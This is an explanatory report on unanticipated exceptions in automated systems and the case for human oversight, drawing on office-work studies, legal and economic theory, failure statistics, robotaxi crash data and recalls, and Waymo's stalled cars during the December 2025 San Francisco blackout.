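# Unanticipated exceptions in automated systems and the case for keeping people in the loop

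## What counts as an unanticipated exception

An automated system follows rules that people wrote or patterns that it learned from data. Sooner or later it encounters a situation that those rules or patterns do not handle correctly, which engineers call an exception. Some exceptions are expected. For example, when a payment arrives without an account number, the software rejects it and a clerk follows a standard procedure to fix it. An unanticipated exception is one for which the designers prepared no response, because they did not foresee the event, its combination with others, or its scale. The usual case for keeping people involved is that they can decide what to do when the software cannot. How well that case holds depends a good deal on the type of exception.

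Exceptions that are individually rare can together affect most cases. One mortgage startup set out to automate as much of its loan approval as it could. Its engineers guessed that at least 90% of the approval conditions, weighted by how often they came up, could be automated, and they were about right. The company still needed people on most loans, because most had at least one unusual feature, though no single feature was common. These features included income from a side job or from alimony, an ex-spouse on the title, a half-finished roof repair, and a government-backed loan with its own paperwork.

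Some invented figures make the arithmetic plain. Suppose a loan file can be odd in 30 ways, each oddity turns up in 5% of files, and they occur independently. The share of files with no oddity at all is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

so about 79% of files need special handling, although any particular oddity appears in only one file in twenty. Now make the oddities rarer and more numerous, say 300 of them at 0.5% each. The clean share hardly moves (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22), but preparing for the oddities becomes much harder. With 30 oddities, writing rules for 27 of them lifts the clean share to 86%. With 300, the same 27 rules lift it to 25%. Real oddities tend to cluster, since a divorced borrower may well have both alimony and an ex-spouse on the title, and clustering leaves somewhat more files clean than these sums suggest. The pattern survives. Engineers call it the long tail: many kinds of situation that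 are each rare but together common.

The startup lost most of the value it had hoped for, because involving a person meant it could no longer give applicants a real answer immediately. That person also had to read the whole file, not just the unusual item, because one document might substitute for another only if some third condition held. Similarly, if a self-driving car is safe on 99 trips out of 100 but nobody can tell beforehand which trip will go wrong, all 100 need a driver. The problem is smaller when unusual cases can wait and make sense without much context, because one person can then serve many machines.

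### Fallbacks and loops

A fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping or handing the case to a person, which is called escalation. Either response needs a trigger, and designers often assume one exists. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists this among the false assumptions people make about oversight. A system that registers high uncertainty may still carry on if its designers gave it no way to defer to a person. The paper suggests, for instance, that welfare software alert a staff member when an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income.

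Automated systems differ in how much control people have over their decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect, as when a loan officer signs off on an application. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can change the outcome in time, though someone may review it later.

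A person's formal role in an automated system can differ from what they do in practice. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it raises no alert, despite evidence that it is wrong. EDPS gives the example of Durham's police force in England, which in 2017 introduced a program that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision and could override the score, but they frequently followed it. An operator who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it is only nominally in the loop. The role also doesn't show how much time the person has to act. For example, a person on the loop of a moving car may have a second or two to understand a scene that the designers never imagined.

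### Exceptions as ordinary work

Researchers noticed long ago that exceptions are a routine part of office work. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, recorded a clerk and a supervisor in the accounting office of a large corporation. In theory, their procedure was simple: match the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice, check the figures, pay, and file everything together.

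An overdue bill arrived for two items of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. The delivery record showed that all eight items had come, but the file of paid bills showed payment for only two of the others. So six items looked unpaid, but the supplier said that paying the bill for two would close the account. After a long search, the clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was page two of two, and that its tax was too high for the one item listed. The missing first page must have covered four more items, which the office had already paid for. The supervisor told the clerk to call the supplier, promise payment for the last two items, and ask for the missing page in return.

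Once that page arrived, the file would look as if the procedure had run by itself. Suchman concluded that workers produce the "smooth flow" of an office, and that a written procedure describes the intended outcome more than the steps to reach it. Fikes and Henderson (1980), at the same Xerox research centre, similarly argued that office work differs in kind from running a program because it requires people to solve problems by drawing on open-ended knowledge of the world. Suchman went further and called full automation of such work "neither possible nor desirable". The claim that it is impossible is dated, since software can now read an invoice and check the tax. But somebody still had to decide whether to pay on an incomplete record, because the written procedure left that open.

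*Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) provides counts that help show how common such trouble is, which one episode cannot do. Strong and Miller studied order processing at a large American electronics manufacturer. They observed the work for eight days and used records of about 1,000 orders. The firm handled some 100,000 orders a year, each with around 250 pieces of information. Managers meant the process to run with little human help, but 100 employees checked and repaired the computers' output.

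Strong and Miller define an exception as any case that a computer system cannot process correctly without manual intervention. By that broad definition, every order was an exception. About 92% of orders left the process with nothing wrong. The other 8%, or 8,000 orders a year, still contained an exception that staff had missed, and some customers received products that did not work as a result. Staff could also add errors, for example by replacing one wrong factory assignment with another.

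Better software would have removed some of this work, and the firm was already updating its programs. Other exceptions arose because departments had different goals. Sales staff had revenue targets, so they submitted "soft" orders with details missing, and manufacturing had reason to accept them whenever it was short of work. Company policy forbade changes in the 30 days before delivery, but a customer could always refuse the goods. When the firm built this policy into its software, changes continued and each one took longer to process, because staff had to resubmit some revised orders as if they were new. The firm did better with a program that worked out product configurations. It handled 98% of orders correctly and, for the rest, showed technicians why it could not finish and let them complete the configuration by hand.

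Strong and Miller exclude fires, floods and other random events, the cases most relevant to unanticipated exceptions, on the ground that nobody can develop an efficient routine for them. They mostly measured how staff handled familiar problems. The study therefore offers good evidence that exceptions are normal but very little that people cope with situations they have never seen. They also worried about deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, because the computers took the simple orders and left staff to face the hard ones without having learned on easy ones.

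The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed in 1967 comparing organisations by two properties of their work. Talking About Organizations' *Comparative Analysis of Organizations*, a podcast's guide to his article, calls them variability and analysability. Variability is roughly how many exceptional cases the work produces, and analysability is how far people can resolve those cases by known methods. Together they give four types of work, shown here with Perrow's industrial examples.

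| | Known methods resolve the exceptions | Exceptions call for experience or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Few exceptions | Routine work (bulk steel) | Craft work (speciality glass) |
| Many exceptions | Engineering work (heavy machinery) | Nonroutine work (aerospace) |

The mortgage startup belongs with engineering work because each oddity had a known answer. Programmers could in principle write code for each one, and the obstacle was cost. That approach is hard to apply to work in the right-hand column, even where exceptions are few. Having many rare exceptions is a different problem from having exceptions that are hard to resolve, and a count of exceptions doesn't distinguish the two. Perrow's scheme also classifies work by the exceptions that workers already meet, so a job can count as routine until a new kind of exception occurs.

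### Novelty in open-world AI

Computer scientists describe this problem in terms of an open world, where new kinds of object, event or behaviour can appear after a system is put to use. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives the example of a program that identifies stream insects in photographs to measure pollution. Dietterich and his colleagues trained it on 54 groups of insects, and it reached about 90% accuracy. But there are some 76,000 species of freshwater insect, and a net dipped in a stream also brings up leaves and rubbish. The program could only assign whatever it was shown to one of its 54 groups. A simple estimate in 2011 put the error rate for separating unfamiliar specimens from familiar ones at 20%, too high for the program to be usable.

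The research field of open-world AI studies such failures. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by "sudden and unannounced changes in the environment that degrade an agent's performance", where the designers did not anticipate the new conditions or the training data did not cover them. The agent, which can be any AI system that perceives and acts, must notice the change and adapt by itself, quickly and from little experience. This excludes sending data back to developers for a new version and calling a person, so the definition covers only part of what people do about unanticipated exceptions.

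Between 2019 and 2023 the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme, SAIL-ON, to test for this ability. In earlier work the same researchers had often built both the agent and its surprises, so DARPA put a barrier between ten teams that designed agents and six that evaluated them. A trial began with an ordinary task, such as a game of Monopoly. At a moment unknown to the agent, the evaluators changed something. Holder and colleagues illustrate the eight types of change with chess: the board gains columns, or captured pieces return to the game after a delay. One measure of success was

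reaction performance = agent's score after the change ÷ ordinary program's score before it

If an ordinary program won 80 games in 100 before the change and the agent won 60 in 100 after it, the agent's result was 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. A second measure used only scores from after the change, dividing the agent's score by the sum of the agent's and the program's. If the ordinary program fell to 40 wins, the agent's share was 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 0.6, where 0.5 would mean no advantage.

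Two results bear on what a fallback can rely on. Some agents kept performing well without detecting any change, because their methods did not depend on what the evaluators had changed. Identifying the type of change also did little to help an agent adapt. On a related benchmark built on an Angry Birds simulator and published in 2024, people outperformed the AI agents of the time. All these tests share a limit that Holder and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the evaluators had thought of every surprise in advance, while a true open-world task is one that nobody has thought of yet.

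### Five kinds

Unanticipated exceptions come in at least five kinds, and later sections sort their cases by them.

1. A new kind of event. When COVID-19 appeared, programs that read chest X-rays had no category for it. Dietterich's other example is the Onewheel, a motorised board with a single wheel, as seen by an automated car.

2. A new combination of familiar events. The accounting office that Suchman observed had surely lost papers before, and deliveries in instalments were routine. Together they produced a puzzle that no step of the procedure addressed. Perrow, in his later work on accidents, called a system "interactively complex" when separate failures can interact in unexpected ways, and a *Book Review* of that work notes that such interactions can disable the backups too.

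3. A familiar event at an unfamiliar scale. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo's driverless taxis had a rule for a dark traffic light, which was to treat the junction as a four-way stop, and they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. With lights out across the city, the requests formed a backlog, according to a company statement that Stanford CIS quotes.

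4. A case that the rules cover, but cover wrongly. The electronics manufacturer opened and merged factories, and its software went on assigning parts by rules that no longer fitted. Dietterich describes an automated car that must keep two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, and the car records that it kept its distance. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare an empty stretch of motorway with an equally empty stretch of road beside a school bus at the end of the school day. A car that checks only for free space would treat the two alike.

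5. A system misinformed about its own situation. Strong and Miller cite a company whose staff routinely corrected the computer's inventory figures before using them. A program that trusted those figures could follow every rule properly and still promise goods that were not there.

These kinds of exception differ in whether they trigger a fallback. The blackout did trigger requests for help, though too many came at once. An unfamiliar object may or may not trigger an alert. An image classifier often responds weakly to one, but Dietterich shows that it assigns many new objects to classes it was trained on. A wrong rule or a false stock figure usually triggers no alert, so the system keeps running and the error is found only if someone is already checking. At the electronics manufacturer, checking meant reading every line of every order for wrong factory assignments.

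## Why exceptions cannot all be listed in advance

Engineers usually deal with an exception by writing a rule for it or adding examples to the training data, so that the system can handle the next case of the same kind. If they could do this for every exception, nobody would need to stand by. Scholars in law, economics and logic have argued that no set of rules can cover every case, and engineers can use simple statistics to estimate how much is likely to remain uncovered after a given amount of testing.

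### Rules that run out

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10) that a law has to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. A lawmaker therefore writes for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes give the wrong result. In the *Rhetoric*, he mentions a man who hits someone while wearing a ring and so breaks the letter of a law against wounding people with iron. In such a case, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle called this correction equity.

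On Aristotle's account, the gap is nobody's mistake, and more careful drafting would not close it. But he says this only of some matters, and a rule for adding up an invoice may have no real exceptions. He also assumes that a human judge does the correcting, because there was no alternative in his time, so the passage is not evidence about what machines can do.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general terms open texture. It arises partly because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and haven't settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but had never weighed that quiet against the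 pleasure of children with toy cars. A judge who faces the toy car therefore has to make a choice, rather than recover an intention, as Aristotle's judge does.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, had already argued, in response to an earlier version of the example, that even plain cases can become doubtful. He imagined patriots mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. Hart still thought that most cases are plain, and the concept of open texture does not include an estimate of how often doubtful ones arise.

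The computer scientist John McCarthy found a similar difficulty with facts instead of laws. In a 1980 paper he considered an old puzzle in which travellers must cross a river in a rowing boat. A program needs a rule that a boat can carry people across. But the boat needs oars and rowlocks, these must be unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can go on adding conditions. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. People hardly notice it, because they assume that a boat works unless something suggests otherwise. He proposed a formal method, circumscription, by which a program similarly assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. This lets the program act without a complete list of conditions, but if the oars are missing and its facts leave that out, it will still treat the boat as usable.

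Driving is full of such conditions. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares two people in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Each has a hand on a pole with a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the correct response depends on how they combine and on clues such as the worker's bright clothing, which may be absent.

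Some philosophers conclude that only people can deal with cases like these. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) draw on Aristotle's idea that a person of good judgement sees what a situation requires without applying a rule. They write mainly about weapons, where a system may correctly identify a legitimate target but miss the reasons not to attack it. They argue that this human ability cannot be codified, and that if it could, engineers would probably have coded it into the machines already.

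It may well be impossible to write good judgement down as a rulebook, but that doesn't show that machines lack it. A neural network isn't a written rulebook either. Wood and Rebera themselves stress that such systems are opaque, meaning that even their developers can't state how they get from input to output. A machine might therefore have a skill that nobody can codify. Machines may lack good judgement for some other reason, but that would need its own evidence.

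### Who decides when the terms run out

Economists found the same gap in contracts. A power station that buys coal from the mine next door can agree a price and a tonnage. But the two firms can't agree in advance what to do about every new pollution law, flooded shaft or change in demand, because they can't think of them all and it would cost too much to write them all down. The contract is therefore incomplete. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) distinguished the specific rights a contract spells out from the residual rights of control, which cover everything else. They defined ownership as holding the residual rights. If the power station owns the mine, it decides what happens in cases the contract doesn't cover.

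Their theory is mostly about who should own what. Giving the residual rights to either firm has a drawback, because the other becomes less willing to invest when it may lose the benefit if something unexpected happens. The more basic point, and the useful one for automated systems, is that someone still has to settle the cases the terms don't settle, and it matters who has the right to do so. This report calls that right residual authority. The supervisor in Suchman's accounting office used it when she had the clerk promise payment on an incomplete file.

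In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied the theory to AI. A designer who trains a system to maximise a reward will leave things out, just as someone drafting a contract does. In their example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. One day there is a vase in its path, and because the reward doesn't account for vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases would walk round it, because law and custom fill in the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that designers should not rely on perfecting the reward, and should also look for ways to let AI systems draw on such outside norms.

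The argument shows that somebody or something must hold residual authority, but not that it must be a person in the loop. A court can settle a case a year later, a default such as "stop and wait" can settle it at once, or a designer can leave the decision to the machine. Which of these is sensible depends on how often unlisted cases come up and how serious their consequences are, and the arguments so far don't cover either question.

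### What a clean record can show

Statistics can. Suppose a system has run n times without a failure. If the chance of failure on each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, and no better than that.

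The rule requires a great deal of testing for rare disasters. RAND, an American research organisation, gives a rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) makes a similar calculation for New York's taxis. The city's 13,437 licensed cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing that driverless cars match that rate would take roughly 400 million miles without a critical crash, or five months' driving for the entire taxi fleet.

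The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, but driverless cars get new software all the time. Koopman said on the Center for Auto Safety's podcast *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* that a company with 300 million miles and no deaths might have made a change yesterday that left its cars a tenth as safe as a human driver, and the old miles would not reveal it. In practice, engineers assume that most updates are improvements. That is probably right on average, but it is a judgement about the engineering that the mileage does not prove.

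A failure rate does not show whether the next failure will be of a familiar kind. There is a neat way to estimate that, which Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Take a log of events, count the kinds that appear exactly once, and divide by the total number of events:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ all events seen

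If a log holds 10,000 events and 400 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%. Those 400 are the only events that would be new to someone who had seen all the others in the log. An event picked at random from the log therefore has a 4% chance of being new in this sense, and the next event should have about the same chance.

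The estimate depends on how finely someone divides events into kinds. Someone who files sofas, ladders and mattresses under "object in road" will find fewer kinds that appear only once than someone who lists them separately. The estimate also assumes that the world isn't changing, leaves out events that nobody noticed, and gives harmless and lethal oddities the same weight. Even so, a company could use it to put a number on a vague worry about unknown unknowns, working from its own records.

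### One hazard or a hundred thousand

Engineers can remove a system's whole hazard with one fix if a single kind of event causes all its failures, but if the same hazard is spread evenly across 100,000 rare kinds, fixing one leaves 99.999% of it. Koopman (2018) worked through a less extreme comparison in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. In both cases, a car meets one unsafe "surprise" per million miles, and the company tests for a billion miles. The table gives his figures and adds what the Good-Turing estimate would be in each case.

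| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises met in a billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | practically all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | close to 0 | about 99% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | all known kinds fixed | 1.01 million |

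The two fleets have the same failure rate before the fixes and the same number of incidents to investigate. In the second case, a billion miles of testing, which Koopman estimates as 25 round trips on every road in the world, yields an improvement of 1%. He calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling. A "heavy tail", in his usage, is a long tail whose total risk is too large to ignore. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an abstract of the argument, concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety.

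Some kinds of real surprises will be more common than others. A company presumably meets the more common kinds first and gains a lot from fixing them, and then the gains shrink. Nobody knows how heavy the tail is on real roads, and Koopman's slide puts a question mark after the heavy tail. The Good-Turing estimate is useful because it can distinguish Koopman's two fleets from their logs alone, long before either fleet's surprises have all been fixed.

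### Learning in place of a list

All of Koopman's arithmetic depends on the assumption that fixing one kind of surprise fixes only that kind. This is roughly true of hand-written rules, but a learning system should be able to apply what it learns from one kind of surprise to others, so people who expect learning to handle the rare cases have a good argument here. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. A rule-based car might need a rule for disco balls, whereas a car that has learned a good general concept of a pedestrian needs only to detect a person in the road, whatever that person is carrying.

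Hypothetically, if learning from each surprise in the 100,000-kind case also prepared the car for 49 related kinds it had never encountered, a billion test miles would prepare it for about 50,000 kinds instead of 1,000. The hazard would fall by half, to one surprise per 2 million miles. If each surprise prepared the car for only nine other kinds, the hazard would fall by about 10%. The dispute is therefore largely about how much learning from one kind of surprise helps the car handle others, which engineers can measure and improve.

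Training should now help systems handle more unfamiliar situations than it used to, partly because large models learn from much of what people have written and photographed, not just from driving data. Dietterich distinguishes what is possible, what the designers know about, and what a system can represent. His insect classifier could represent little beyond its 54 groups, but he argues that a large general model can represent nearly everything people know about. Even if it has never been shown a Onewheel, it should be able to describe one and tell it apart from known objects. He adds that what such models have learned may be unreliable, and that they still don't cover events outside human knowledge. Models that reason in steps before they answer can also apply general knowledge to an odd scene, if there is time. Ullrich and colleagues think driving software has to move away from "if this,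 then that" rules to cope with the variety of the real world, though they judged in January 2026 that human drivers were still better at taking in all the relevant context.

Simulation helps with rare events. A world model is a network that learns from recorded driving how scenes develop and can then generate new ones. Developers can use it to give a car thousands of encounters with something that real cars meet once in a decade. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what somebody thought of. That objection has less force against a world model, which can produce combinations that no engineer specified. But the model may get an event wrong, or never produce it, when the recordings contain nothing similar.

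A large fleet also encounters rare events often. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so the fleet regularly encounters pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. An event that a single driver would meet once in ten lifetimes may happen to such a fleet every few weeks, and every car can benefit from it, whereas human drivers don't learn from each other's close calls in that way.

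### What the crash records show

Robotaxis are a fair test of these hopes because they drive in an open world and American operators have had to report their crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, since 2021. Comparing their crash rates with people's is difficult because human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, whereas robotaxi companies had to report even scrapes until mid-2025. The estimate of unreported crashes comes from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

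In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with reports of 977 separate incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed those that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. They read the reports of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

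A crash rate can be calculated only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers did.

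The weak point is the judgement about what a reasonable person would report. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for mentions of police involvement, and found them in 16% of the incidents they had judged not reportable and 68% of those they had judged reportable. In total, about 180 incidents across all companies mentioned police, close to the 159 they counted as reportable, so their total is probably about right even if many single judgements are not. The comparison leaves out motorways, which driverless Waymos were not using at the time. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a careful driver.

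Waymo's own figures cover more miles than the IIHS study. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. The company adjusts the human rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. It gives no separate figure for deaths because, it says, its cars have driven too few miles. A record with no fatal crashes can mislead when the mileage is this limited. At the human rate, Waymo's 50 million miles in the IIHS study would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

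Insurance claims support the same conclusion and avoid the problem with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The comparison found 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer than for recent cars with modern safety aids, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

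Part of the robotaxis' advantage comes from often travelling empty, with nobody inside to hurt, rather than from how they drive. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash reports from all American operators and compared them with a national sample of human crashes. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, against 66% of the human ones. Among robotaxis with people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how bad the crashes were, not how many there were, and trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in other ways. Waymo's crashes that set off an airbag were also down by 82%, which empty cars can't explain because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

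Taken together, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do on the streets where Waymo operates. This evidence doesn't apply to other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage.

### Odd cases behind a good average

A machine can have a low crash rate and still handle unusual events poorly. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that people have 4 crashes per million miles, 3.9 of them in ordinary traffic and 0.1 in odd situations. A machine that cuts the ordinary crashes by three quarters and triples the odd ones would have 0.975 + 0.3, or about 1.28, crashes per million miles. That is 68% fewer crashes overall, the same as the IIHS result. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are three times worse than people in odd situations, but the overall rate couldn't show it if they were.

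Some failures don't appear in crash figures. In the autumn of 2025, Waymos in several cities drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records 12 citations and no collisions, and says that Waymo had installed a software fix in all affected cars by 17 November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. So for some months the fix did not fully work even in the situation it was designed for. Koopman suspects that systems that learn the whole task from sensors to steering have this problem in general, since engineers can't easily tell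 which new examples will remove an unwanted behavior.

Other recalls followed. In May 2026, ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* reported that on faster roads the cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also describes a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

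Anybody would have put most of these situations on a list. Floods, roadworks and school buses are in every driver's handbook, and only the hidden police officer looks like a combination that a sensible engineer might have missed. So the recalls are poor evidence that unforeseeable events are what cause driverless cars to fail. They show that a company can know of a type of event and still fail to make its cars handle it. Koopman would count them all as edge cases, because he treats any mistake by a mechanically sound car as proof that it had too little training for that situation. That definition rules out any counterexample and blurs the difference between events that nobody foresaw and events that the engineers foresaw but got wrong.

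*How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes a better argument about severity. It treats reducing total harm as the starting point for judging safety, but not as enough to settle the question. A company could prevent many ordinary crashes and still have no good explanation for the parents of a child hurt beside a school bus.

### How much of the argument survives

The claim that no list of exceptions can be complete is well supported. Aristotle, Hart and McCarthy explain why in principle, and a log in which many kinds of event appear only once suggests it in practice. But a system without a complete list need not fail at whatever is missing, because people have no such list either and a system that generalises doesn't need one. It is hard to say how well current systems generalise to events that are new to everybody, because crash rates combine those events with ordinary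 traffic. Whether a system can tell that a case is new is a separate question.

Koopman acknowledges that every human driver also eventually meets something unfamiliar, but thinks people mostly cope, partly because they notice that something feels wrong and slow down to give themselves time. That is plausible, but the crash comparisons don't test it, because the human figures include any crashes people had in unfamiliar situations and nobody has separated them out. An argument for keeping a person involved therefore needs evidence that people handle the particular kind of exception better than the automated system does, with the time and information they would actually have.

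Residual authority, the power to decide what to do in cases nobody listed in advance, is always needed. A company can give it to the software or a remote worker, or it can set a fixed rule such as pulling over. A self-driving car that stops at a junction during a blackout needs one of these, however well it normally drives.

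## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The San Francisco blackout began on Saturday 20 December 2025 with a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets, mainly because their fallback of asking a person failed. State regulators later asked what had happened, and both Waymo and the city replied.

### The afternoon and evening

Some traffic lights had gone dark by noon. Waymo's cars treated these intersections as four-way stops, but sometimes a car asked a staff member for confirmation and waited for the answer before crossing. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours.

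Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo blocking traffic. They had to move it so that other crews could get in, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back to their depots, but only because its own buildings had lost power. Around the same time, the city's 911 dispatchers started phoning Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

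At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, in streets that were already clogged. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when somebody would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

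At 5:32 pm, fire crews set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue. The city sent robotaxi companies an electronic message telling them to avoid the area, and a second five minutes later. A Waymo blocked one of the fire crews anyway. Dispatchers called the hotline about it at 5:43, and ten minutes later one of them was still on hold.

Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and started parking its cars or bringing them in. The city received the most reports of stuck robotaxis after that, between 6 and 8 pm. The company resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

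### What the counts measure

Waymo's representative told a hearing on 9 January that the number of cars that had stopped was a trade secret, as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company released it. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent time in the blackout area and had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

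Some accounts have mistaken the number of stoppages for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers on one page to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. The Voice of San Francisco reasonably concluded that some cars had stopped more than once. The average was about 1.9 stoppages per car.

Not every stoppage happened at a dark signal. Waymo said that the total includes cars held up by congestion or by other people's erratic driving, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than 23 for every 100 signals crossed, so the four-way-stop rule mostly worked.

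More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to go and retrieve the car. Waymo has kept the length and location of each stoppage confidential. These matter more than the total, because a two-minute wait on a side street and a half-hour blockage of an ambulance each count as one stoppage.

According to the city's figures, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already unusually busy, with 3,978 emergency calls that day against an average of 2,785. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a city bus or tram, delaying one of them by 41 minutes.

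The city and Waymo both probably missed some incidents. The city documented at least four in which emergency workers moved a car themselves, whereas Waymo knew of two. SFMTA thinks its own figures are too low, because staff had more urgent work than reporting robotaxi incidents. It also concedes that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, because junctions without working traffic lights slow everyone down and nobody counted how often human drivers got in the way.

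### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, people elsewhere answer queries from a vehicle's software or suggest a path, usually without steering the vehicle. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how their remote assistance worked. One of them was Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the company's remote staff to dispatchers who advise human truckers. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, it should reach a safe state, for example by pulling off the freeway.

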